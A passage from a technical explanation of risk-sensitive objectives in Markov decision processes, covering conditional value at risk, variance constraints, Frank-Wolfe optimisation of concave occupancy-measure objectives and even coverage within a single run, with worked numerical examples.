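The expectation is the average shortfall below y. Raising y by a small amount adds that amount to the first term but increases the shortfall in every run that ends below y. The gain outweighs the loss as long as the chance of ending below y is less than α. The best y is therefore the boundary of the worst α share of outcomes, where the formula gives the average of those outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev published the formula in 2000, and Xia and Ma point out that it resembles the one for variance.

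In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used it to optimise Markov decision processes. For a fixed y, the agent minimises the expected shortfall below y, which is an expected utility of the total. In the earlier example, the agent twice chooses between losing 5 and a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 10. This approach corrects the greedy method there, again at the 10 per cent level.

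The optimum is reached at y = 90. If the first gamble loses, the agent has −10. Gambling again leaves it with 90 or −20, an average shortfall of 0.1 × 110 = 11, while losing 5 instead leaves a shortfall of 105, so the agent gambles again. If the first gamble wins, the agent ends with at least 90 whatever it does next. Gambling first therefore gives an average shortfall of 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, compared with 10.5 for losing 5 first and then gambling. The best plan starts with the gamble and scores 90 − 1.1/0.1 = 79.

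After a win, the agent is indifferent between the second gamble and the certain loss, although the gamble is worth 94 more on average. The conditional value at risk does not change with improvements above the boundary, so it is sensible to break such ties in favour of the higher mean.

The outer search must again cover the whole range of y. At y = −10, the best inner plan is never to gamble, and −10 is also the boundary for that plan, so an algorithm that alternated between optimising y and optimising the policy would stop there. Checking only the possible totals is enough, because one of them is always a best value of y. Rounding y down to a grid with spacing δ lowers the objective by at most δ, because it reduces the first term by at most δ and never increases the shortfall.

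The entropic value at risk also involves a search over one number, the risk coefficient, but its inner problems don't require the accumulated reward.

### Limits on the variance

Penalising variance doesn't solve every problem that limits variance. In the earlier one-stage example with a variance limit of ½, the best policy randomises. But an agent that maximises the mean minus c times the variance never gains by randomising, whatever the value of c.

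The reason is that the set of possible means and variances is not convex. Suppose an agent can choose a sure 0 or a sure 1, or toss a coin between them. Both sure options have a variance of 0, but a fair coin gives a mean of ½ and a variance of ¼. The agent can't get a mean of ½ with no variance, although that point lies halfway between two results it can achieve.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis replace the variance of the total reward W with its mean square, E[W²]. In the augmented process, each final total w contributes w times its probability to the mean and w² times its probability to the mean square. Both are linear in the occupancy measure, so the set of achievable pairs of mean and mean square is convex. A linear program can then determine whether some policy has exactly a given mean and variance. If rewards are whole numbers, this takes pseudopolynomial time.

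Finding the lowest variance for a required mean takes more work. The algorithm divides the range of means into narrow intervals. In each interval, a linear program finds the lowest mean square. Subtracting the square of the interval's upper end from it gives an estimate of the variance. The algorithm then picks the lowest estimate among the intervals that meet the requirement.

The guarantee allows a small error in the variance and a small change in the required mean. The running time is pseudopolynomial but can still be very long. For totals between −1,000 and 1,000 and an error of at most 1 in both quantities, the interval width in the proof means solving about 6 million linear programs.

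The algorithm must first round any rewards that aren't whole numbers. If each reward is between −K and K and the algorithm rounds it down to a multiple of δ, the mean square over T steps changes by at most 2KT²δ. With K = 1, T = 50 and δ = 0.0001, it changes by at most 0.5.

Zero variance is a simpler case. For each possible total k, Mannor and Tsitsiklis check whether the agent can guarantee a total of exactly k, even if an adversary picks each chance outcome from those with positive probability. This takes one backward pass over the augmented states.

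### Concave functions of the occupancy measure

Some objectives don't concern the total reward at all. A robot that explores a building may want to spend its time evenly across the rooms. With two rooms and shares of time p and q, one measure of evenness is

F = 1 − p² − q²

which is the chance that two randomly chosen moments fall in different rooms. It is 0 if the robot stays in one room and ½ if it divides its time equally. F is a function of the occupancy measure, but it isn't linear, so no fixed reward for each room can replace it.

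F is concave, which means that mixing two occupancy measures gives at least the average of their scores. An agent can maximise such a function with a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. Near the current occupancy measure, F is almost linear, and its slopes measure how much a little more time in each room would add to the score. The agent uses these slopes as rewards and solves the additive problem. It then mixes the new policy with the old one and recalculates the slopes.

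Suppose the robot chooses a room at the start and stays there, and the first policy always chooses room 1. The slopes are −2p = −2 for room 1 and −2q = 0 for room 2, so choosing room 2 solves the additive problem. Mixing the two policies equally gives shares of ½ and ½. Both slopes are now −1, so no policy earns a higher additive reward than the mixture. Because F is concave, the mixture is therefore optimal. If each new policy had replaced the old one instead of being mixed with it, the robot's policy would have alternated between the two rooms forever.

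Elad Hazan and colleagues used this approach in 2019 to make agents explore without any external reward. Their objective was the entropy of the states visited, another concave measure of evenness. With this objective, states that the current mixture visits less often have higher rewards.

In 2021, Tom Zahavy and colleagues described a wider class of such methods as two-player games. One player chooses the rewards and the other chooses a policy that does well under them. If both use suitable learning rules, the average of the policies' occupancy measures approaches the optimum. The same framework covers imitation, where an agent tries to match an expert's occupancy measure.

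Each round of the Frank-Wolfe method solves an ordinary additive problem on the original states, so the agent doesn't need to store past rewards. For smooth objectives, the method's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

Mean minus variance doesn't fit this method, even on augmented states, because it is convex in the occupancy measure. It equals E[W] − cE[W²] + c(E[W])², where the first two terms are linear in the occupancy measure and the last is the square of a linear function. Unlike a concave function, a convex function can have local maxima that are worse than the global maximum, as in the choice between the sure 0 and the sure 3.

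### Even coverage in a single run

The robot that tosses a coin once and then stays in one room covers the rooms evenly on average, but it sees only one room in each run. Suppose the robot can also change rooms, and each run has ten steps. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Evenness of the average shares | Average evenness of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin once and stay | 0.5 | 0 |
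| Toss a coin at every step | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Change rooms at every step | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An objective defined on the occupancy measure can't distinguish between these policies. Mirco Mutti and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2022, arguing that an agent often has only one run or a few, while the usual theory in effect assumes infinitely many.

For a concave F, the average score across runs can never exceed the score of the average outcome. Peng and colleagues point out that a policy can maximise the score of the average outcome and still have an average score of zero. In their example, a taxi that tosses a coin each day to choose between three rides in A and two in B averages 1.5 rides in A and 1 in B. The square root of the product of these averages is 1.22, higher than the 1 it gets for serving both neighbourhoods. But on any single day, one neighbourhood gets no rides, so the score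 is 0.

The average is the right standard when many runs count together. If n robots each toss a coin once, the evenness of their combined time is, on average, ½(1 − 1/n), which is 0.45 for ten robots and 0.495 for a hundred. A company with many taxis could serve two neighbourhoods well by assigning each car to one of them, but a company with a single taxi couldn't.

To optimise the score of a single run, the agent can count its visits to each state, include the counts in the augmented state, and receive F at the end. This makes the value additive again, but the number of possible sets of counts grows quickly. With 10 states, there are 92,378 after 10 steps and about 4 × 10^12 after 100. Peng and colleagues' algorithm also applies if each state is treated as a separate kind of reward, but its running time is pseudopolynomial only when the number of kinds is fixed.

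Mutti and colleagues proved that an agent with memory can optimise the entropy of a single run without choosing actions at random, whereas policies that use only the current state generally do worse. They also proved that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard.
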